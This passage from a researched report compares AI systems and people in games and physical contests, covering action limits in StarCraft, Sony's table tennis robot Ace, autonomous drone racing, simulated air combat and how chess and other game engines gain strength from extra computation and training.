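expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%. The last column below shows the expected score against an opponent with the normal limit, calculated from the ratings with this formula.

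| Limit compared with AlphaStar's | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating | Expected score against the version with the normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 5–6 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 30% |

Halving the permitted action rate barely weakened the program, while cutting it to a tenth made it much weaker. Surprisingly, removing the limit also made it worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions spent their training perfecting the details of combat and learned fewer strategies. All the versions had the same amount of training, so a longer run might have changed their ranking.

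Each rating comes from 11,000 games, far more than any match against people could provide, but all of them were played on one map, with one race, and against other programs. A burst of perfectly aimed commands might gain much more against a person, who cannot keep up with it, than against a program that can. The results from Blade & Soul are a reason to take that possibility seriously. The table therefore shows that a program can learn to play just as well at half the October rate, but not whether bursts won the matches shown in January.

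The camera also made a difference. In a separate test, agents trained only by imitating human games beat the built-in "elite" opponent 96% of the time when they could see the whole map and 87% when they had to use a camera.

### Where skill survives the loss of speed

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map in games that often last more than half an hour. OpenAI gave its program, OpenAI Five, a reaction delay of about 200 milliseconds. The program lost to professional teams in August 2018, but in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 (LoLNow, *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"*, 2025). The delay was similar both times, so the improvement must have come from something other than faster reactions, mainly much more training.

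A delay of a fifth of a second matters little when a player is deciding where to send an army or which part of the map to give up, because the player has many seconds or minutes to decide. In Melee, many opportunities last only a fraction of a second, and the same delay uses up most of that time. This probably explains why programs with human-like limits reached the top league in StarCraft and beat the champions in Dota, while the delayed Melee agents fell short of a strong professional. Long games also contain opportunities this brief, especially in battles, which is why AlphaStar's critics concentrated on its fighting.

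Even the limited programs kept some of the machine's advantages. The Melee, Blade & Soul and StarCraft agents received positions, health and other details directly as data, while their opponents had to find them on a screen. The Quake agents worked from images, but they played people without a limit on reaction time. None of these matches combined human limits on sight, reaction and clicking.

### The match against T1

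Elon Musk proposed a match with all three limits in November 2025. Grok 5, a model his company xAI was developing, would play the best human team at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2, in 2026. Under his terms, quoted in TheGamer's *The worst news you've ever heard*, the model would watch the monitor through a camera with no better than normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a person. According to Sheep Esports (2025), the reigning world champions, T1, accepted at once, and a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes the game, offered to discuss it. T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he believed his team would win.

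No report of the match had appeared by early December 2026. It still had no date in April, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*. On 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Musk still described Grok 5 as a future model that should overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

Musk's terms set a maximum speed, but a model of this kind might be too slow to reach it, since the models that Tang and colleagues tested acted much less often than people in games. Groktimus, a newer model described in kv.by's *Tesla и SpaceX представили ИИ-модель Groktimus*, avoids part of that delay. It processes continuous video of a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard as events happen, without stopping to analyze one screenshot at a time. In its first public demonstration, it played the action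 game Diablo IV at about the level of human players, though not in a match against them. Its developers plan to have Grok decide what to do while Groktimus operates the mouse and keyboard.

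## Reaction speed in the physical world: table tennis, drone racing and air combat

In a video game, a program's commands take effect almost immediately, but a robot has to move a racket or an aircraft, which takes time however fast its computer is. Its response time therefore depends on how quickly it decides what to do (speed of thought) and how quickly its motors can do it (speed of body). Machines now decide much faster than people, but people still beat them in some contests.

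### Ace, from camera to racket

Ace is a table tennis robot from Sony AI. Its arm has eight joints, two of which slide so that it can cover the width of the table. Nine cameras photograph the ball 200 times a second to locate it. Three other sensors, which register only changes in brightness, measure its spin up to 700 times a second. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, Sony AI's paper, reports a delay of 10.2 milliseconds for this sensing stage. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, then sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second and can correct the swing while the ball is in the air.

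Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the latency of the whole system as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. Fast shots travel at about 20 metres a second, so before each side begins to respond, the ball covers

Ace: 20 × 0.0202 ≈ 0.4 metres

person: 20 × 0.23 = 4.6 metres

A table tennis table is only 2.74 metres long, so human players have little time to react and rely on predicting the shot from the opponent's swing. The robot Ace reacts fast enough to track the ball itself.

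In April 2025, this elevenfold lead in latency let Ace compete evenly with strong amateurs, but not with professionals. Ace played best-of-three matches against five "elite" players and best-of-five matches against two members of Japan's professional league. The elite players had over ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026).

| Opponents | Matches won and lost by Ace | Games won and lost by Ace |
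|---|---|---|
| Five elite players | 3–2 | 7–6 |
| Two professionals | 0–2 | 1–6 |

Ace's low latency helped most clearly when a ball clipped the net and changed direction, since no one can predict such a bounce from the opponent's swing. But Ace also scored 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together scored eight from theirs, according to Sony AI (2026). A server has nothing to react to, so those points came from the serve's spin, speed and placement.

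Opponents could also exploit Ace's habits. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten and lost to the robot, told Sony AI that Ace put complex spin on its return when the serve had complex spin. A simple serve drew a simpler return, which Takenaka could attack. The project's leader, Peter Dürr, told Reuters that professionals are very good at adapting and finding weaknesses, and that his team was still working on this (Dunham).

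### The matches of 2026

Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. Between February and April 2026, it played eight more professionals, all of whom had a current or past world ranking and had never faced it. The match counts in the next table are based on the scores in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won and lost by Ace |
|---|---|---|
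| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 2–0 |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 3–0 |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 3–1, then 2–0 |
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 3–0 |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 1–2 |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 2–0 |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 1–1 |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 0–3 |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches, including 13 of 14 against women and 4 of 10 against men. Some of the rankings are old. Miu Hirano was ranked fifth in the world in 2017 but 31st when she played Ace. The matches against Nagao, Shiomi, Ono and Okano were internal assessments without external umpires.

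Ace had the same lead in reaction time over men and women, so that lead alone cannot explain the difference in results. Hirano guessed that Ace would rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. Sony AI's measurements partly support her. The professionals hit the ball about as fast as Ace did, but some put far more spin on it than Ace could.

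Several things had changed since April 2025:

- A new training reward encouraged Ace to anticipate where it would hit the ball and start moving there early.
- The network that controls the arm had roughly doubled in size, to 4.5 million weights, and the one that judges its actions during training had grown eightfold.
- The training data included shots from matches against professionals, and the simulator modelled the ball's flight and bounce more accurately.
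- A new search method produced more varied serves that were more reliable in practice.
- The robot was over 4 kilograms lighter and had stronger motors in two joints.
- Ball detection took about 8.5 milliseconds, down from about 10.

The last change is the only one that clearly shortened the time Ace needed to notice the ball. If the rest of the response took as long as before, total latency fell from 20.2 to about 18.7 milliseconds, and Ace's lead over a person grew from 209.8 to 211.3 milliseconds, less than 1%. Such a small gain is unlikely to explain how Ace went from losing both its matches against professionals to winning 17 of 24.

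Rewarding Ace for anticipation probably helped more. As it trained on faster shots, it had less time to get into position. Eliminating the computer's delay would have gained it only another 19 milliseconds, because the arm still had to travel. Starting the movement earlier could save time that a faster computer couldn't. As a result, Hirano noticed that the robot already seemed to be in position wherever she aimed. It then stopped before hitting the ball, which made its shots harder to predict.

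Fast reactions may still have been important. Ace had them throughout, and its other improvements might have been worth much less without them. To measure how much they contributed, Sony AI could add artificial delays to Ace's responses, as Firoiu and colleagues did with their Melee agents, and have it play the same people at each delay.

Research on human players adds a little evidence. *Anthropometric and Motor Profile of Table Tennis Players*, a systematic review, reports that quicker reactions were associated with higher rankings in some youth groups. But elite and regional players did not differ significantly in simple visual reaction time, and among senior men, higher rankings were associated with faster movement.

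The players' unfamiliarity with the robot may also have helped Ace. Hirano said she usually works out what an opponent expects and notices when they are discouraged, but could do neither with a machine. Shiomi, the only one of the eight who came back for a second session, won one match of four in February and lost both in March. The first session did not visibly help her, though Ace may also have improved in those three weeks. Takenaka's discovery about simple serves suggests that more experience with the robot would help players more.

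Ace's fast reactions may have led to a bad habit. Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when stepping back would allow a better shot. This behaviour emerged in training, and Dürr dislikes it because it may narrow the range of shots Ace plays.

### Drone racing: the win of April 2025

Drone racers steer through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The gates don't move, so a good pilot can learn the course and plan each turn in advance. A computer's low latency mainly helps it correct small errors before they grow, which lets it fly faster and closer to the gates.

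Autonomous drones first beat human champions in laboratories. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes time trials in which a drone outraced three champions. The drone had lower latency than the humans, but it also had a motion capture system, whose fixed cameras supplied it with its near-exact position.

At the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League championship in April 2025, autonomous drones raced without that help. The organizers supplied the drones and designed the track, according to Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), and each autonomous drone had to navigate with one forward-facing camera and its motion sensors. TU Delft's drone won the knockout tournament, beating three human world champions in turn. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) explain in *MonoRace* that its neural network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, without the usual layer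 of control software in between. The network could take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds.

The drone's recorded times for two laps were 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.71 seconds, but the pilots may have been able to fly faster. In the three heats that people won, their drone opponent has no recorded time, presumably because it failed to finish, and a pilot whose rival has crashed has no reason to take risks. The 19.71 came from the only heat in which both competitors have a time, which another team's drone won by just over half a second.

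The Delft drone's human opponents also have no recorded times in the quarter-final and semi-final. Neither competitor has a recorded time in the final, though a team member told ESA (2025) that the drone crossed the line first. Most of these heats seem to have been decided by which competitor completed the course at all.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks to fly at different speeds. One that finished in about 23 seconds completed 38 of 43 flights, while one that finished in about 17 completed five of seven. The faster network crashed twice, both times because hard turns pushed the accelerometer beyond its range and the drone lost track of its position. The team fixed this by having the drone calculate its acceleration from a model of its flight whenever the sensor became unreliable. This made fast flight safer but did not make the drone react any sooner.

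### The fastest lap and the race

Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion, has raced another team's autonomous drone, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), under unusually fair conditions. In *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025), Kim's drone had the same motors and frame as the autonomous one, and carried lead-filled copies of its computer and camera to match its weight, so neither drone was physically faster. They raced on two tracks, one in an arena and one in a larger hangar where the team had no motion capture data for tuning its drone.

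| | Kim, average lap (seconds) | Drone, average lap | Kim, best lap | Drone, best lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 4.71 | 4.65 | 3.84 | 4.40 |
| Hangar | 5.80 | 6.02 | 5.05 | 5.92 |

Kim flew the fastest lap on both tracks, but he also flew more laps (196 to the drone's 6 in the arena and 63 to 45 in the hangar), which gave him more chances of an exceptional one. The drone was far more consistent. In the hangar, the standard deviation of its lap times was 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for Kim's.

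The drone's motors were powerful enough for it to fly faster. They could lift about seven times its weight, but the software planned its route as if they could lift only 3.8 times, to leave a margin for error. When the team reduced the margin, the drone started to fail at a hairpin turn. Its speed there was limited by how accurately it could follow a faster route, not by motor power.

The drone had another weakness in side-by-side races, where it consistently followed its line even when another aircraft was in the way. Three of its four crashes in the hangar were collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them and flew on.

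Kim met TII's drone again in January 2026, in a best-of-nine final at the second Abu Dhabi championship. DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* reports that the drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, in 12.032 seconds, 0.8 seconds faster than the Delft team's. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that in the early heats Kim often let the drone take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. With the score at 4–4, Kim pushed harder from the start of the last heat and won after the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

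Aaesha Al Shehhi, one of the drone's developers, said the difference between Kim and the drone was the ability to recover. Kim had also fallen during the contest, but he carried on. The drone was sensitive to unfamiliar lighting and to disturbances from nearby aircraft, and a single disruption usually ended its heat.

A simple model shows how a larger lead in lap time can make a drone less likely to win. Suppose a drone wins every heat it finishes and its human opponent never crashes. If the drone finishes 60% of its heats, it has a 73% chance of winning a best-of-nine final. If it flies a little slower, but still faster than the person, and finishes 90% of them, its chance rises to 99.9%. Speed beyond what the drone needs to stay ahead gains it nothing, and the extra crashes make it lose more heats. Kim could benefit from this without being faster than the drone, as long as he stayed close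 enough to win when it made mistakes.

### Air combat

In a dogfight, the opponent manoeuvres in response to every move. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight Trials by matching a program from a small company, Heron Systems, against an experienced F-16 pilot. Both flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns, and the program won 5–0.

The software received the exact position and motion of the enemy aircraft at every moment, which no real sensor could guarantee, while the pilot had to find his opponent through a virtual reality headset. Heron's program won largely by flying straight at him and firing in the brief moment when the two aircraft faced each other. Such shots demand very precise aim, and American pilots' training rules forbid them because of the danger of collision, but a collision in a simulator harms no one. The pilot changed his tactics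 for the fifth round and lasted longer, but still lost. Quick reactions surely helped the program, but the score doesn't show how much they contributed compared with perfect information and freedom from risk.

Real flights have removed some of these advantages. In September 2023, DARPA and the United States Air Force let AI software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. The safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but the Air Force did not publish who won.

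In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI system called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur flew the aircraft in simulated combat at distances too great for the pilots to see each other, and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab said the tests had succeeded but gave no score, so neither programme has publicly shown that AI beats human pilots in the air.

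At that range a missile may take a minute or more to arrive, so reacting a fifth of a second sooner matters far less than choosing well when to fire and when to turn away. Fast reactions matter more in close combat, where an aircraft with nobody on board could also be built to turn harder, because trained pilots can withstand only about nine times the force of gravity, and only briefly. The X-62A and the Gripen E both carried people, so they could not use that advantage.

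## Looking further ahead: what extra computation buys in board games

In chess, the board doesn't change between moves, so quick reactions don't help unless a player is about to run out of time. A faster computer has an advantage because it can examine more possible moves and replies before choosing one. Programmers call this *search*, and board games offer the cleanest measurements of the benefit of searching more.

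### How speed becomes depth

A simple chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those replies, until it reaches a set depth. It scores every position at that depth, for instance by counting the pieces. Then it works backwards from these scores, assuming each side will choose its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best result it can force.

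Programmers measure depth in plies. One ply is a turn by one player, so a full move, with a turn for each side, is two plies. If each player has *b* moves to choose from, a search to a depth of *d* plies has to examine

*N* = *b*ᵈ positions

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn. Looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. The number of positions grows faster in chess and Go. After each player has moved once, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000.

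If the computer becomes twice as fast, it gains

extra depth = log 2 ÷ log *b*

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so doubling a computer's speed lets it look a fifth of a ply further ahead, or a tenth of a full move. To look one full move further, it would have to be 35 × 35 = 1,225 times as fast.

Serious programs avoid most of this work. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can drop that move without looking at the other replies. In the best case, this shortcut (alpha-beta pruning) roughly doubles the depth that a given amount of work can reach. Modern chess programs, known as engines, also cut short any line that looks unpromising. Stockfish has been among the strongest engines for over a decade. Its developers' *Useful data* page reports that, from the starting position, Stockfish 17 reached a depth of 40 plies after searching 41 million positions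 and 50 plies after 423 million. Ten times the work added ten plies, so each doubling added about three. Each of these plies is worth less than a ply in the simple program's search, because most lines end long before the stated depth.

Doubling an engine's speed and doubling its thinking time have the same effect, since both double the number of positions it can examine. Testers usually vary the time because that is easier.

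### What a doubling is worth

Extra depth matters only if it wins more games. Chess uses the same Elo scale as the AlphaStar tests, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. An old rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling an engine's speed adds 70 points. A thousandfold lead in speed is about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. By this rule it gives

10 × 70 = 700 points

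expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−700/400)) ≈ 0.98

Each doubling of speed multiplies the odds in the faster engine's favor by about 1.5. Ten doublings turn an even match into one with odds of 56 to 1, so the faster engine should score 98%.

The history of computer chess seems to support the rule. Thompson, Ge and Manso compared the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ratings rose 242 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 points per doubling. In Go, they found a rise of 246 points per tenfold increase. They conclude that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase.

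But hardware and software improved together over those six decades, so comparing old programs on old machines with new programs on new machines attributes some of the gains from better programming to hardware. In chess, the researchers attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power and only 12% to everything else. That is hard to believe, because a modern program running on an old machine plays better than the programs written for that machine at the time.

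Testing a single program at different speeds avoids this problem. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs (not the Thompson of the study above) did this with his chess machine Belle, playing versions that searched to different depths against each other. Belle's rating rose from 1,235 at four plies to 2,328 at nine, but the fifth ply added 335 points and the ninth only 120. Diogo Ferreira (2013) later estimated a gain of about 66 points per ply for the engine Houdini, though a ply in a modern engine takes much less computation than one of Belle's.

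In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Michael Hippke (2021) tested a wider range of speeds. He had Stockfish 8 play against itself with half the thinking time, then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all. The next table groups his results into eightfold steps.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain per doubling | Expected score of the faster version after an eightfold speedup |
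|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,100 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 271 | 99% |
| 34,100 to 273,100 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 105 | 86% |
| 273,100 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 70 | 77% |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 21 | 59% |

The largest gain from a doubling was 335 points, at the slow end, and the smallest was 14, at the fast end. The rule of 70 points per doubling is about right in the middle of the range. If an engine at the fast end gained 14 points from each of ten further doublings, a thousandfold lead in speed would add 140 points and give an expected score of 69%, compared with 98% under the rule. A good desktop processor of 2021 could run Stockfish 8 at 71 million positions a second, so in a quarter of a second it could search more positions than the highest entry in this table.

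Belle's gains in points from each extra ply fell by almost two-thirds as it searched deeper. Under logarithmic growth they would have stayed about the same, because each ply multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor. It therefore seems unlikely that Ken Thompson mistook steady logarithmic growth for a flattening curve, although one commenter on Hippke's post suspected that he had.

The bottom row of Hippke's table probably understates the gain. At least one of the matches behind it had only 100 games, too few to measure a difference of 14 points. The developers of Stockfish measured a similar eightfold increase in thinking time over 1,000 games and found a gain of 218 points, with 561 wins, 5 losses and 434 draws. They started their games from a variety of prepared openings. Hippke used none, which may have led to more draws. The Stockfish results also show the gain shrinking as games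 get longer, but the gains are larger than Hippke's. In games six times shorter, the same increase was worth roughly 390 points.

### What draws and copies do to the figures

Strong chess engines draw most of their games against each other. In *Elo gain by core doubling*, chess forum member fastgm played the engine Komodo 14 against itself, giving one side twice as many parallel threads as the other.

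| Threads | Gain in Elo | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 78 | 68% |
| 8 against 4 | 59 | 73% |
| 32 against 16 | 25 | 81% |
| 64 against 32 | 33 | 81% |
| 128 against 64 | 4 | 84% |

The last row is misleading because the computer had only 64 cores, so the final doubling added no processors. But even in the rows above it, draws keep the possible gain small. If 81% of games are draws and one side wins all the others, it scores 59.5%, which amounts to a lead of 67 points. More speed can increase that lead only by turning some of the draws into wins.

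In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, one member attributes this to the nature of chess. A player above a certain standard may be able to draw against any opponent, however strong. Faster search can find a winning move only if one exists, and a competent opponent may never allow one.

Testers get around this by starting games from positions in which one side already stands better and having each engine play both sides. The Stockfish developers matched Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17 from both unbalanced and balanced openings, with about 72,000 games per match. When they raised Stockfish 14's time from four to eight times its opponent's, it gained 42 points from the unbalanced openings and 12 from the balanced ones. The extra calculation was the same, but in balanced positions most of it had no effect on the result. Blass (2026) writes in *I wonder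 what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that today's top engines gain almost nothing from doubled speed. This is roughly true of their results in ordinary chess, but those results understate how much their play improves.

Matches between versions of one engine distort the figures in the opposite direction. In its developers' own tests, Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3. On a rating list that includes many different engines, the gap was 379, according to Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). One likely reason is that two versions evaluate positions in much the same way, so the stronger one finds nearly everything the weaker one finds and a little more. An unrelated opponent makes different mistakes, some of which may occur in positions where extra depth doesn't help. Copies of an engine also share its weaknesses, so matches between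 them cannot reveal flaws like those people have found in superhuman Go programs.

Engines can also be compared without Elo, by measuring how much extra time the weaker one needs to play as well as the stronger one. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time in very short games and 16 times as much in games six times longer. The ratio grew because extra time improved play less and less as games got longer.

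Good software can therefore make up for a great deal of speed. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov's rating on a desktop computer from 1994. His later measurements moved the date to 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. They showed Stockfish 8 reaching Kasparov's rating by examining between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it got through that many in less than a thousandth of a second. Deep Blue, with its 1997 software, would have been far faster than a desktop computer of that year running Stockfish 8, but would have had no clear advantage over it.

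### Training before the game

An engine can also do much of its computing before the game begins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied this in Hex, where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board and a draw is impossible. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself and uses its network to guide its search.

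Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until the program approached perfect play. With twice the computation of its opponent, a program won roughly two-thirds of its games. Jones points out that a simple contest gives the same result. Suppose each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent would win two-thirds of the time, and one with a thousand times as many would win 99.9% of the time. Perhaps each program has a stock of strategies that grows with its computation, and the program that happens to have the better strategy wins, but Jones treats the match as a coincidence until it is found in other games too. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later work found a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

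Hex also has a ceiling, because a perfect player gains nothing from more computation. On a 9 × 9 board, just under three hours of training on one graphics processor was enough for perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones then varied how much the programs searched during a game. A program with ten times as much training played equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. A program with enough training can therefore win with very little search during the game, and an opponent who sees only how quickly it moves will underestimate how much computation went into each move.

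### When the pieces are hidden

Chess and Go programs can search forward from the current position because both players see the whole board. A poker program can't simply do this, because the opponent's cards are hidden and the exact position is unknown. It also has to account for what its bets reveal, and vary its play so that the opponent can't infer its cards.

Search was still key to superhuman play in no-limit Texas hold'em, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025). That game hides relatively little information. Each player holds one of 1,326 possible pairs of cards, and the two players' hands can combine in about 1.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to keep in memory.

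Zhang and Sandholm extended search to Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Their program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, often hundreds of thousands. On each turn it picks a few hundred at random and builds a tree of possible moves from them. It computes a strategy for each side such that neither could do better by changing only its own, extends the tree where those strategies lead, and repeats this until time runs out. On consumer hardware, Obscuro beat the game's top-ranked player 16–4.

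The researchers also played Obscuro against copies of itself with half the thinking time, in matches of 10,000 games. The table gives the averages.

| Thinking time per move | Score of the side with twice the time | Gain per doubling in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| From 1/16 to 1/2 second | 56.5% | 46 |
| From 1/2 to 2 seconds | 53.9% | 27 |
| From 2 to 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

Fewer than 16% of the games in any match were draws, so draws cannot explain most of this decline. In Fog of War chess, a faster player does run out of useful things to calculate, partly because calculation cannot reveal the opponent's hidden pieces.

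Stratego hides far more information, since each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that DeepMind left search out of its Stratego program, DeepNash, because the number of possible arrangements made it intractable. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) found a way to add search. Their program, Ataraxos, uses one network to guess likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces and another to play out each candidate move against those guesses, up to 40 plies ahead. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

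Ataraxos took 1.26 seconds per move, less than people take, but moving faster explains little of this result. The table compares versions of the program that used different amounts of search.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 10 plies, 200 trial games | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 40 plies, 1,000 trial games | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| The same, without the tie to the trained network | 1.26 | 1,733 |

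Using more than 300 times as much computation added 123 points, which gives an expected score of 67% against the version that did not search. In the last version, Sokota and colleagues removed a rule that keeps the search close to the moves the network has learned to prefer. This version did just as much computation but was far weaker than the one that did not search. It found moves that worked against its own model of the opponent but failed against other players.

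The program played against a person, Niemeijer, in Barrage Stratego, a smaller variant of the game. It beat him by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws without search, and by 31 to 14 with 5 draws with search. Niemeijer had more experience of its style in the second series, which should have helped him. But each series had only 50 games, so the improvement in the program's score from 55% to 67% could be partly luck.

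Ataraxos gained most of its strength from training, in which it played 163 million games in a week on 16 chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 45,000 years to play as many. The program had already used this advantage in throughput before it played Niemeijer.

### How much people gain from thinking time

People also look ahead, but they examine far fewer positions than computers do and depend more on recognizing familiar patterns. Bruce Burns (2004) compared players' ordinary tournament ratings with their results in five-minute chess, which allows less than 5% of the usual time. The five-minute results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings. Strong players evidently keep most of their lead over weaker ones when nobody has time to calculate much.

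That finding is about rank, so it doesn't show how much better everyone plays with more time. Games against a fixed opponent would measure that better. The volunteer project Leela Chess Zero has provided something close to this by letting people play "odds" games against its neural network engine, Leela, which starts without one or more of its pieces. A knight is usually counted as worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

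In early 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up only a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, in which players had three minutes each or a roughly equivalent time control. After the organizer added one second per move, Leela's performance was more than 100 rating points lower.

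Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. In a 70-move game, the extra second per move raised a player's total time from 180 seconds to 250, which is about half a doubling. Taken at face value, a full doubling would be worth about 200 points to a person this short of time, even though Leela got the same extra time. Part of that gain must have come from practice, since most players had met Leela at the faster setting first. Still, people under such time pressure seem to gain more from extra time than a modern engine does.

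The project's post *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicts this pattern in all handicap games. The player with the extra piece already has a winning position and needs time mainly to avoid mistakes. Leela is in a losing position and has no forced win to find, however long it calculates. So anyone who can beat Leela at knight odds in a slow game has a "fair time control", a faster setting at which the two are evenly matched. This setting shows roughly how much thinking time a knight is worth, which differs from player to player.

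### Playing from a worse position

The next table gives results against individual players. Hikaru Nakamura is one of the best fast chess players in the world. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* is the source of his scores. Jeffery Xiong is a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, and Felix Xie is an international master, a lower title.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed of the games | Result |
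|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for knight | Xie | Blitz, 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Leela won 32–25 |
| Queen for knight | Xiong | Blitz, 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize. Several other grandmasters tried, but none came close to an even score. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and said his earlier practice against Leela at queen odds had helped.

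People do better in slow games than in fast ones, but they are starting to need larger handicaps there too. In November 2025, 19 strong players faced Leela in Jerusalem, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. In most games, the human had an extra rook. For decades, experts had assumed that a master would win with that advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that this is no longer certain.

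Faster calculation is only part of the explanation. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it rates all moves in a lost position as about equally bad. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random cannot lose in the long run but also never exploits an opponent's habits. To win from behind, Leela has to choose objectively worse moves that people tend to answer badly. It often keeps the position closed, so that its opponent cannot easily use the extra material, and waits for the opponent to make mistakes under time pressure and in complicated positions.

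Leela learned this mainly through training. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman recalls that the first versions used a setting that made Leela assume weaker replies. Networks trained for particular handicaps then proved much stronger. According to a comment relayed in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, even these networks assume one fixed opponent level for each handicap rather than adjusting to the individual player.

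One reader of Hippke's work on old engines asked how much material an AI could make up for with more computation, since the answer might help show how far a more capable AI could overcome a shortage of resources. Leela's results partly answer this by showing that a player with an overwhelming material lead can lose game after game to a better player when there is little time to think. But Leela plays both better and faster than its opponents, so the scores don't show how much of its advantage comes from speed. Measuring that would require slowing Leela down in steps while giving the same people the same time on their clocks.

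Several features of chess make a comeback easier than it would be in most conflicts. Leela can compute exactly how each move will change the board, while a government or an army acts in a world that may be too unpredictable to search. Leela could also train with the same handicap in millions of practice games. Its opponents had to move when their turn came and could not use their lead to bring in more pieces, stop the clock or call for help.

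Players also had to win to get the prize. They reported that draws were fairly easy to get, since Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves while it was still far behind. In a conflict where the stronger side only has to keep what it has, a draw would often be enough.

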